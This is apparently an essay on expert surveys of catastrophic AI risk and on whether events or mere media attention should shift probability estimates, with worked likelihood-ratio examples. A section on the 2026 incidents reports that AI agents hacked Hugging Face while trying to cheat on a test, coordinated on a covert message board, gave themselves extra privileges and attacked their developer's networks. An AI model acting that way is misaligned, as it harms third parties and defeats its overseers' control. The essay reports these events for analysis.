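| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Share who chose it as a top concern |
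|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside top five | – | 5–10% | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Outside top five | – | 5–10% | 21.6% |

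"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The last three rows of the table are closely related. They cover AI that spreads falsehoods by accident, people who use AI for propaganda or surveillance, and personalised misinformation that leaves a society without agreed facts.

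The experts' concerns were widely spread. The most popular choice received only a little over twice the 12.5% expected for each risk if every expert had picked three at random.

### What the mean conceals

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the panel thought the first more likely to end in catastrophe. This is possible because the mean adds up all five levels:

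Mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

where p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm, and so on. In the following example, only the catastrophic row and the means come from the study. The other figures are invented to fit them.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 4% | 2% |
| Minor | 17% | 17.2% |
| Substantial | 26.5% | 27.2% |
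| Severe | 31% | 37% |
| Catastrophic | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| **Mean severity** | **3.49** | **3.49** |

Competitive dynamics has a lower chance of catastrophe, but a higher chance of severe harm offsets this in its score. The scale counts the step from severe to catastrophic as one point, the same as the step from negligible to minor. The first step is a difference of at least $90 billion, while the second may be a few thousand dollars.

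Suppose the typical losses at the five levels are $5,000, $500,000, $50 million, $5 billion and $500 billion. The expected loss would then be about $109 billion for dangerous capabilities and $85 billion for competitive dynamics, even though their means are identical. About 98% of each expected loss comes from the catastrophic level, so the chance of catastrophe is much more informative than the mean for ranking risks by expected harm.

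The true difference between these two risks is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. The two figures also come from different, partly overlapping groups, with 120 experts claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

The choice of measure also changes the order of other risks. Environmental harm isn't among the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, but with pragmatic mitigations its estimated chance of catastrophe is 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities. False information is among those five, but its estimated chance of catastrophe drops below 10% with pragmatic mitigations.

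The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, an interactive page of the results, lets readers switch between the chance of catastrophe, the mean and the full distribution. It describes the chance of catastrophe as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", which is easy to misread because the experts gave probabilities rather than choosing a level. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average probability they gave to catastrophe. It would be the same whether every expert had said 21.5% or about a fifth had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out.

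### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

Saeri and colleagues found the clearest mismatch in "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who trust AI systems too much or come to depend on them emotionally or practically. It ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be especially salient, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

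A gap of twelve places may overstate the disagreement between the two rankings. The five highest mean severities lie within 0.05 points of each other, and scores across the whole list cluster around "substantial", so a few tenths of a point can separate the top of the list from the lower half. The team also chose overreliance as its example from 24 risks, and two noisy rankings of 24 items will usually disagree sharply about one or two of them.

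If the gap is real, it could be because different people produced the two rankings. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. The specialists may know that the harm is usually modest, while the other panelists may have read alarming stories about people and their chatbots, which is the kind of salience the team has in mind.

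The groups overlapped, however, because each expert claimed expertise in an average of about eight of the 24 risks. Experts also didn't simply name their own fields as top concerns. About 60% claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, more than for any other risk, but it wasn't among the top five concerns. Fewer than a third claimed expertise in each of the two most common concerns, weapons and power centralisation.

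A direct test would compare how often the 111 specialists and the other 161 experts chose overreliance. If the specialists rarely chose it, the gap comes mainly from people outside the field. If they chose it as often as everyone else, they worry about it despite considering it relatively mild on the severity scale, and the difference between the groups can't explain the gap.

Another possible explanation is the severity scale. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, weaker social ties and loss of autonomy, but none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is about loneliness, mental health or the loss of skills. The column for human and civil rights might cover some loss of autonomy, but its examples are restrictions imposed by others, which hardly fit people who have stopped thinking for themselves.

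The experts' comments fit this explanation well. One expert justified a severity rating for overreliance with the example of lawyers who had submitted court documents with citations invented by AI, which could cost $10,000 in a single case. That sum is the threshold between negligible and minor harm on the scale. Another expert, who named overreliance as a top concern, described a harm that has no obvious place on the scale: a gradual erosion of human judgement that would be extremely hard to reverse once institutions had adapted to it.

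This explanation works less well for disinformation and loss of consensus reality, which also ranked higher by concern than by severity. The scale has a column for democratic norms, and its description of catastrophic harm from malicious content includes a global breakdown of truth and trust, so experts who cared about those outcomes could have counted them in their severity ratings.

Experts on the same panel, answering the same question, ranked their worries by different rules, and some of their reasons had nothing to do with severity. The expert who worried about the erosion of judgement had deliberately left out risks that were highly probable but likely to be dealt with soon. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years". A third chose risks that were already causing harm. A fourth roughly combined likelihood and scale, as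 the expected-harm formula would require. The team published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common each approach was.

An expert could sensibly rank a moderate risk near the top because it is neglected. If an extra million dollars would do more to reduce overreliance than to reduce cyberattacks, a funder might reasonably spend it on overreliance even though cyberattacks do more damage. The Delphi study had no question about how easy each risk would be to reduce, so nobody can tell how much this affected the rankings.

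The evidence for salience is weaker. Two experts who named information risks among their top concerns mentioned Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released during the study. The release may have given them new evidence or only a vivid reminder of the risks. News also influenced the severity ratings, so the two measures can't be distinguished by assuming that only the lists of concerns reflect it. One expert gave no probability to merely minor harm, citing a US Senate hearing that September at which a father described his son's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. This was a correct use of evidence, because a single death counts as substantial harm on the scale used.

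At least the list of 24 risks ruled out simple forgetting, although salience could still influence which risks on it seemed most real.

For overreliance, the missing kinds of harm are the best-supported explanation of the gap, because they appear in both the definition of the risk and the experts' reasons. Neglect and irreversibility are the next best supported. Salience may also have contributed, but the study did not measure it. Estimating its share of the gap would require a separate measure of how salient each risk was.

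### When severity ranks higher than concern

Competitive dynamics shows the opposite pattern: it tied for the highest mean severity but was not among the top five concerns. The omission of some kinds of harm can't explain this, because it would make severity ratings too low rather than too high.

A race between AI companies does harm indirectly, by making other events more likely, such as the release of a system that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. An expert rating the severity of the race can include all of those consequences, and one wrote that quite severe scenarios could be traced back to it. But if experts can pick only three top concerns, they may prefer to name the cyberattack.

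This also means the 24 severity ratings can't be added up into a total for AI. If a race leads to a cyberattack that costs $200 billion, the loss could count under competitive dynamics, under weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps under dangerous capabilities.

Experts may also worry less about races because they think they know how to slow them down. One expert wrote that the industry could do "very easy things" to reduce the pressure, such as insuring one another and setting common minimum standards. The panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, a larger proportional drop than for weapons and cyberattacks. Low salience could also explain the lower concern, because a race is abstract and has no victims to picture.

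### The question that was missing

One more question would have narrowed down the explanations considerably. After choosing their top three concerns, all 272 experts could have picked from the same 24 risks the three they expected to do the most harm by 2030, as the severity scale defines harm. The two questions would then have differed only in the criterion for choosing.

If overreliance had come eighth again, the experts would have been ranking it by expected harm, and the gap would have come from who rated severity or how the team calculated the scores. If it had fallen to about twentieth, the same experts would have been worried about something other than harm as the scale defines it. The team would not have known whether that was neglect, a kind of harm missing from the scale, or salience. But it would have known that the word "concerned" had produced the difference, and could have asked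 the experts who moved overreliance down the list why it had worried them.

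## Changes after events: new evidence or more attention

Members of the Delphi panel may have learned something from the release of Sora 2, or it may only have reminded them of a risk. The events of 2026 raise the same question on a larger scale. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. If experts raise their estimates after such news, they may be responding correctly to evidence, reacting to the increased attention, or both.

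### How far an event should move an estimate

An event is evidence that a catastrophe is coming only if it is more expected when one is coming than when one isn't. The **likelihood ratio** measures how much more:

Likelihood ratio = P(event, if AI will cause a catastrophe) / P(event, if it will not)

To apply it, convert the old probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Then multiply:

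New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A researcher who puts the risk at 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. At 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, which is about 2.1 times as high. She should therefore double her estimate after an event only if the event was about 2.1 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

| Estimate before the event | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 2.1 | Ratio of 5 |
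|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 83% |

With a likelihood ratio of 2.1, one expert should add about a tenth of a percentage point and another 18 points, even if they agree completely about what the event means, because they started from different probabilities.

Few people could state such a ratio, but an easier check uses only how likely they thought the event was. The researcher's 5% was already an average of what she would believe after an attack and what she would believe without one, weighted by how likely she thought the attack was. If she was 90% sure it would happen, her estimate afterwards can't exceed 5% / 0.9, or about 5.6%. She can consistently double her estimate only if she had given the attack a chance of 50% or less.

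By the same logic, she should lower her estimate when nothing happens. Suppose she started at 5%, gave an attack a 30% chance by the end of the summer, and would have raised her estimate to 10% if one happened. If there was no attack, she should have lowered it to about 2.9%, because 30% of 10 plus 70% of 2.9 is about 5, her starting estimate. An expert who raises her estimate after every incident and never lowers it in between is making a mistake.

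Another mistake is to count the same event more than once. Someone might read three articles about one attack and treat each as a new event with a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Their estimate would rise from 5% to 10%, then 19%, then 33%, though only the first increase could be justified.

### Signs of a salience effect

If attention caused a rise, the rise should fade as coverage declines. When Sjöberg and Engelberg showed people films about dramatic risks, the resulting changes faded within ten days. Evidence, however, is just as strong after coverage ends. Experts might still have good reason to lower their estimates later, for instance if an investigation finds that a trivial and fixable error caused the incident. A fall therefore points to salience only if no new evidence has appeared.

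Salience can also raise estimates of risks that have nothing to do with the event. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had students read a newspaper-style account of one person's death and then estimate how many people die of various causes. The story raised the students' estimates for many causes, and it raised them no more for causes similar to the one in the story than for others. An attack by AI agents is good evidence about how well companies control their agents but poor evidence about whether AI will weaken democracy. If experts raised their estimates of both risks equally after such an attack, general alarm would be a more likely explanation than the new evidence.

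The third sign is that people react to famous incidents and ignore equally informative ones that got little coverage. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes one such case. In the report on the July attack, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had given themselves extra privileges and attacked OpenAI's internal networks more than once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode", but the affair is named after the break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* mentions a "widely-ignored" report that US troops had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output, with military planes already in the air.

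Experts can't react to incidents they have never heard of. OpenAI agents started a message board on an obscure German wiki in May, but researchers didn't find its roughly 18,000 messages until September. Experts who left their estimates unchanged in June weren't ignoring that evidence. A fair comparison would use near misses that specialists knew about but most newspapers didn't cover. A late discovery like the wiki is also evidence that other incidents remain hidden, which can justify a larger reaction than the incident alone would.

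### ESPAI from 2022 to 2024

Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves, AI risk received more attention than in any previous year. AI Impacts ran the 2022 wave from June to August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the 2023 wave in October. Between the two waves, hundreds of researchers and company leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

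| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, median | 5% | 5% | – |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, mean | 14% | 9% | – |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% | – |

Researchers' risk estimates did not rise in 2023 despite the headlines about AI, which suggests that headlines alone do not raise them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the mean probability of an extremely bad effect fell from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. For a single person's estimate to fall that much, the year's events would have to be about 0.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. The researchers hadn't ignored those events, since their 50% date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer. They apparently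 took ChatGPT as evidence of faster progress but did not conclude that the result would be more dangerous.

This is evidence against a strong and lasting effect of attention on stated probabilities, but not against a brief one, because the researchers answered about five months after the extinction statement. If the statement had frightened them for only a few weeks in June, their October answers would not have shown it.

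In the next wave, the median doubled to 10%, but opinion changed much less than that suggests. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to the 51% that Portfolio reports for 2024, which was enough to move the median from one popular round number to the next. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A person whose estimate moved that far would need a likelihood ratio of 1.16, compared with 2.1 for a move from 5% to 10%.

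With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four or five points, so there was probably some real difference between the two groups of respondents. It didn't come from a general increase in worry, because the researchers' ratings of concern fell slightly over the same period:

| Share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% | 83% |
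| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

Each of these falls is small enough to be noise. But if researchers had simply become more frightened of AI in 2024, their ratings would probably have risen along with the probability they gave to extinction.

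Opinions on the pace of development also moved unevenly. The share of respondents who would feel most optimistic with slower progress was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, but the share who chose "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose most before ChatGPT's release, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and no single event explains that rise. It then rose only to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

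### Different people in each wave

ESPAI draws a new sample of researchers for each wave, so a change between waves can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues. To check whether this affected the results, it looked separately at the 58% of that year's respondents who had published at the original two conferences. Their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

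The check covers only the change of venues. The field also grew quickly, so many people who published in 2023 had not been eligible a year or two earlier. The general extinction question had only 149 respondents in 2022, too few to detect small changes. The share of invitees who took part fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

A small difference in response rates between more and less worried researchers could produce the whole rise between 2023 and 2024. Suppose that nobody changed their mind, and that 46.5% of all invited researchers would have given at least 10% in both years. If 11% of these researchers replied in 2024 but only 9.2% of the others did, the overall response rate would be 10% and they would make up 51% of respondents, as Portfolio reports.

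Events can cause such a difference. A researcher who has been reading about AI risk all month may be more willing to open an email about the future of AI. Salience would then raise the survey's result without raising anyone's estimate. Surveying the same people each time removes most of this problem, although some drop out.

Even if researchers did change their minds, it would be hard to tell why. More than a year separated the two waves, and several developments in that time might have worried them. To find out, AI Impacts would have had to ask respondents what changed their minds, or survey them shortly before and after a particular event.

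### The attack and the resignation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to CBS News, a review by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

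Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, argued that the models' ability to carry out the hack should have surprised nobody. Several cybersecurity benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them into an attack. The UK AI Security Institute had found that two models could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network. It had also described a model that, when mistakenly given an impossible task, tried to get into the system testing it.

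An expert who had followed this research and was already nearly certain that the models could carry out such an attack had little reason to change her estimate when she learned that they could. The less a finding surprises someone, the less it can raise her estimate. If she was already 90% sure that the models could do it, confirmation could raise a 5% estimate to 5.6% at most.

Epoch AI distinguishes what the models could do from what they chose to do. Experts had less advance evidence that hundreds of agents would join a serious crime to cheat on a test than that they could, so the choice could justify a larger change in risk estimates. The likelihood ratio of that choice depends on a disagreement that existed before July. Someone who thinks agents with badly chosen goals are the main route to catastrophe will consider the attack much more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if not.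 Someone who thinks companies will find and repair such faults long before they become deadly will expect a few attacks like this one either way, so their ratio will be near 1.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, which came with a public warning, provided less new information about AI systems. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity in the next decade. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger had posted an estimate of more than 10%. But most respondents in every ESPAI wave had given a non-zero chance to an extremely bad outcome, and Hinton had told CNN in August that his own figure was 10–20%. Hinton added that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

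Newspaper readers who had never heard of these estimates learned from the posts what insiders believe, but a researcher who already knew that many of her colleagues would say 10% learned almost nothing from hearing it again. She might have learned something if she thought Coxon had seen evidence inside the company that outsiders lacked. In his post, as the Los Angeles Times quotes it, he describes how powerful he expects the systems to become and what their builders believe, and mentions no unpublished finding.

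Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the breaches had not prompted the study but had led the public and policymakers to a reckoning about AI risks. The study concerns people who use AI to kill, whereas the agents in the July breaches acted without instructions from any attacker. The breaches are relevant to the study because they show what the models can do, but they are weak evidence about how many terrorists will try to use them.

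### Old estimates in new stories

News coverage can make an estimate look like a reaction to an event that happened after the estimate was made. On 27 July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi panel's ratings and referred to the previous week's news about Hugging Face. The experts had given their last ratings in November 2025, eight months before the attack. In September, Scribner used a chart of the same ratings to illustrate Anthropic's warnings. A reader who saw both articles could easily think that experts had responded to the news twice, each time putting the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at about one in five.

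ESPAI's 10% median also can't reflect anything that happened in 2026. It was published in the month of Coxon's resignation, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio uses this timing to defend the researchers, arguing that the survey shows a concern measured for years rather than a media panic.

### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews did collect its answers after these events, questioning its 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Asked to choose the greatest risk from AI in the next ten years, they answered as follows, according to Playtech:

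| Greatest risk in the next ten years | Share |
|---|---|
| Misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation | 37.9% |
| Structural effects, such as concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions | 28.2% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend | 20.4% |

Of the researchers, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. While 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. About 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

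The poll also included a question closer to ESPAI's than the one about plausibility. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 41% gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. These similar figures do not by themselves show that researchers' opinions stayed the same after three years of rapid progress, an attack by 700 agents and a widely reported resignation.

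The poll can't support that conclusion or the opposite one. Cybernews had not asked the same questions before July, so the October answers have no baseline. A "catastrophe" may be much milder than extinction or disempowerment. The samples also differ, and 44% of the Cybernews respondents came from Europe. With 103 people, a result of 42% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, even if the respondents are a random sample of researchers. A second poll of the same size would not help much, because the share would have to change by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

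The ranking of risks is also hard to interpret. If the July attack, an example of misaligned AI, had dominated respondents' thinking, one might have expected misalignment to come first, but it came third. However, the option for human misuse named cyberattacks as an example, so someone with the attack in mind could have chosen that instead. Respondents also had other cyberattacks to think about. Big Technology reports that security professionals called the month "Black October" because AI was revealing software flaws faster than many could fix them. Misuse had also led the open answers in the University College London survey two years earlier, before any of these events.

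Alliancy reports that the results came amid growing tension, which Coxon's resignation had revived. The timing is right, but without an earlier wave for comparison, the poll can't show that the tension affected the answers.

### Waiting for a repeated panel

No one appears to have published an expert panel's answers to the same questions about AI risk from both before and after July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to make this comparison, because its LEAP survey goes to the same experts repeatedly and the ninth wave closed on 10 June, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

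That wave measured what the experts thought before the disclosure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face case can't have given them the idea of a serious AI cyberattack, although earlier incidents may have influenced them.

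The institute also asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going by these figures, an event could legitimately raise an expert's estimate by changing how fast she thinks AI is progressing. Suppose she considers only these two scenarios and gives the rapid one a 20% chance. Her overall probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If the July attack convinces her that the rapid scenario is as likely as the slow one, her estimate rises to 3%. So a large change in her view of the speed of AI doesn't quite double her estimate of the risk. Anyone who gives these conditional probabilities and goes from 1.8% to 10% must have learned something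 else as well, or be reacting to something other than evidence.

Repeating the wave would also test whether alarm about the attack spreads to forecasts of largely unrelated risks. The wave included forecasts of cybercrime losses, to which the attack is relevant, and of large democracies becoming authoritarian, to which it is almost irrelevant. If only the cybercrime forecasts changed, the experts would probably be responding to evidence.

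A comparison would have to allow for the trend before July. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how great an effect AI would have on society by 2040. It reports that experts and superforecasters raised their expectations in those nine months, before the attack. Expected impact is different from expected harm, but if estimates of harm were rising at a similar rate, a higher figure in late 2026 might only continue the trend.

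Exact terms also make it harder to count a striking event that doesn't answer the question. The ninth wave asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that the suspension, though an obvious candidate, didn't meet the terms because Anthropic had already released both models.

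### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the same people twice in one evening, though most of them weren't AI experts. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

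Their mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In odds, this is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Mean change |
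|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, and the way the changes varied with familiarity fits that interpretation well. A newcomer can learn a lot from hearing the arguments for the first time, while someone who has read them all has already taken them into account. All the groups gave similar estimates before the talk, so different starting points don't explain the pattern.

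Greater salience would produce the same pattern, however. The talk made an AI catastrophe easy to imagine, which would have most affected people who hadn't imagined one before. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among newcomers. Learning something could have this effect, but so could hearing a vivid and coherent story.

A second survey a month later would have helped to separate the two, because an effect of vividness should fade. A control group that attended a talk on something else would also have helped. Some respondents may also have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening to a speaker who expected the worst. The size of the change is uncertain too, because the answer options were ranges, and a person who moved from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points. The ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers, are too few to support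 a conclusion.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This ratio compares two statistical explanations of the answers, and shows that the excess of rises over falls was very unlikely to be a coincidence. It differs from the likelihood ratio used to judge an event, because it does not measure whether the talk was good evidence of danger.

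### Headlines and the public

A headline contains much less evidence than an hour of discussion, so a change that follows a headline is more likely to come from increased attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits.

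Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, and their results count against it. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried more about immediate harms than catastrophic risks throughout.

For surveys of experts, the results suggest that news will affect ratings and rankings differently. If headlines add to one worry without reducing the others, a respondent who rates each risk separately can raise her rating for extinction and leave the others unchanged. A respondent who can name only one greatest risk has to drop her earlier choice to name extinction, even if the earlier choice worries her as much as before. Participants answered soon after reading the headlines, so the experiments didn't measure how long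 the added concern lasts. They were also members of the public, and a headline would usually add little to what AI researchers have already read about the subject.

Polls of the public tell us even less about experts. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll came ten days after Coxon's resignation became news, but Americans may have been just as worried in June.

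### How COVID-19 reordered the list of global risks

The longest series on how events change stated risks is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which has been published since 2006 and covers much more than AI. Its rankings are now based on an annual survey of people in business, government, universities and civil society. The survey usually runs in late summer or autumn, and the report appears the following January.

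In the 2020 edition, based on answers from autumn 2019, infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact and did not make the top ten by likelihood. COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks of publication. A year later, infectious diseases ranked first by impact and fourth by likelihood. The 2022 edition ranked them sixth among the most severe risks of the next ten years. In 2023 they were outside the top ten for both the next two years and the next ten.

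The rise was at least partly justified. The pandemic showed that a new virus could close schools and borders in most countries at once, which many respondents had probably doubted. The fall is harder to justify by the evidence. Vaccines and immunity had reduced the danger from COVID-19 by late 2022, but had done much less to reduce the chance of a different virus in the next ten years.

The West African Ebola epidemic had produced a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The 2015 edition, based on a survey during the epidemic, ranked the spread of infectious diseases second by impact. A year later, that risk was no longer in the top five.

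A risk can also fall in a ranking because others have risen. By the 2023 edition, Russia had invaded Ukraine and prices were climbing quickly, so respondents could have been as worried about pandemics as before and still ranked them lower. The Forum had also replaced its separate ratings of likelihood and impact with questions about severity, and its respondents change from year to year. Even so, two rises and two falls that follow the news this closely are hard to explain without salience.

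AI shows no such jump so far. The Forum first listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk in the 2024 edition, the first with a survey after the release of ChatGPT:

| Edition | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

Before 2024, respondents could rank only broader technological risks, so part of ChatGPT's effect was to change which risks the survey listed. ChatGPT also seems to have raised the ranking of a related risk, misinformation and disinformation. In the two-year ranking, it rose from outside the top ten in 2023 to first place in 2024, when generative AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce and many countries were about to hold elections.

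The surveys behind all three editions were done before the Hugging Face attack, so the 2027 edition will be the first that could reflect it. Because the attack has already happened, it should most affect the two-year ranking, where AI has stayed near the bottom. If AI rises sharply in that ranking and falls back within two or three editions while AI systems continue to improve, it will have followed the same course as infectious diseases.

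## Structured elicitation and forecasting panels

The World Economic Forum's respondents decide for themselves what a phrase such as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" includes, and whatever is in the news can influence their interpretation. Structured elicitation leaves less to interpretation. An organiser specifies an event, a deadline and the evidence that would settle the question, then leads experts through fixed steps to a numerical estimate. Risk analysts and ecologists developed the two best-known procedures for subjects such as nuclear safety and threatened species, where data are scarce.

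### Lowest, highest, best

The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Each expert researches it alone, then gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best estimate, in that order. Experts have to think of reasons why the catastrophe might not happen to find the low figure, and reasons why it might to find the high one. The best estimate comes last because experts who start with one tend to stay close to it.

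A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts compare their reasons. Afterwards each expert privately revises her figures, and the facilitator averages the new best estimates. With three experts and invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best estimate | Best estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
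| B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| C | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Average** | | | **7.8%** | **7%** |

During the discussion, the experts discover that B's estimate included a pandemic caused by a pathogen that terrorists design with an AI system's help, and that A's and C's did not. The facilitator rules that it counts, so A and C raise their estimates. B lowers hers after C explains how hard such a pathogen would be to make. The average hardly changes, but all three are now estimating the same event.

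In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared their answers with the outcomes. A group's average answer was almost always better than its members' individual answers, and discussion improved the judgements further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

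Organisers can check whether an expert's range for a quantity such as sea temperature contained the true value, but they can't check a range for the probability of a single catastrophe this way, because the event either happens or doesn't. In that case, the range mainly makes the expert consider reasons for a higher or lower probability and shows colleagues how firm her estimate is. During discussion, one participant's vivid story can make the same scenario salient to the whole group. Revising estimates privately protects people from pressure to conform, but they will still remember the story.

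### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA usually gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) set out an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they respond. A seed question about AI might be "What percentage of the problems on this test will the best model solve next month?"

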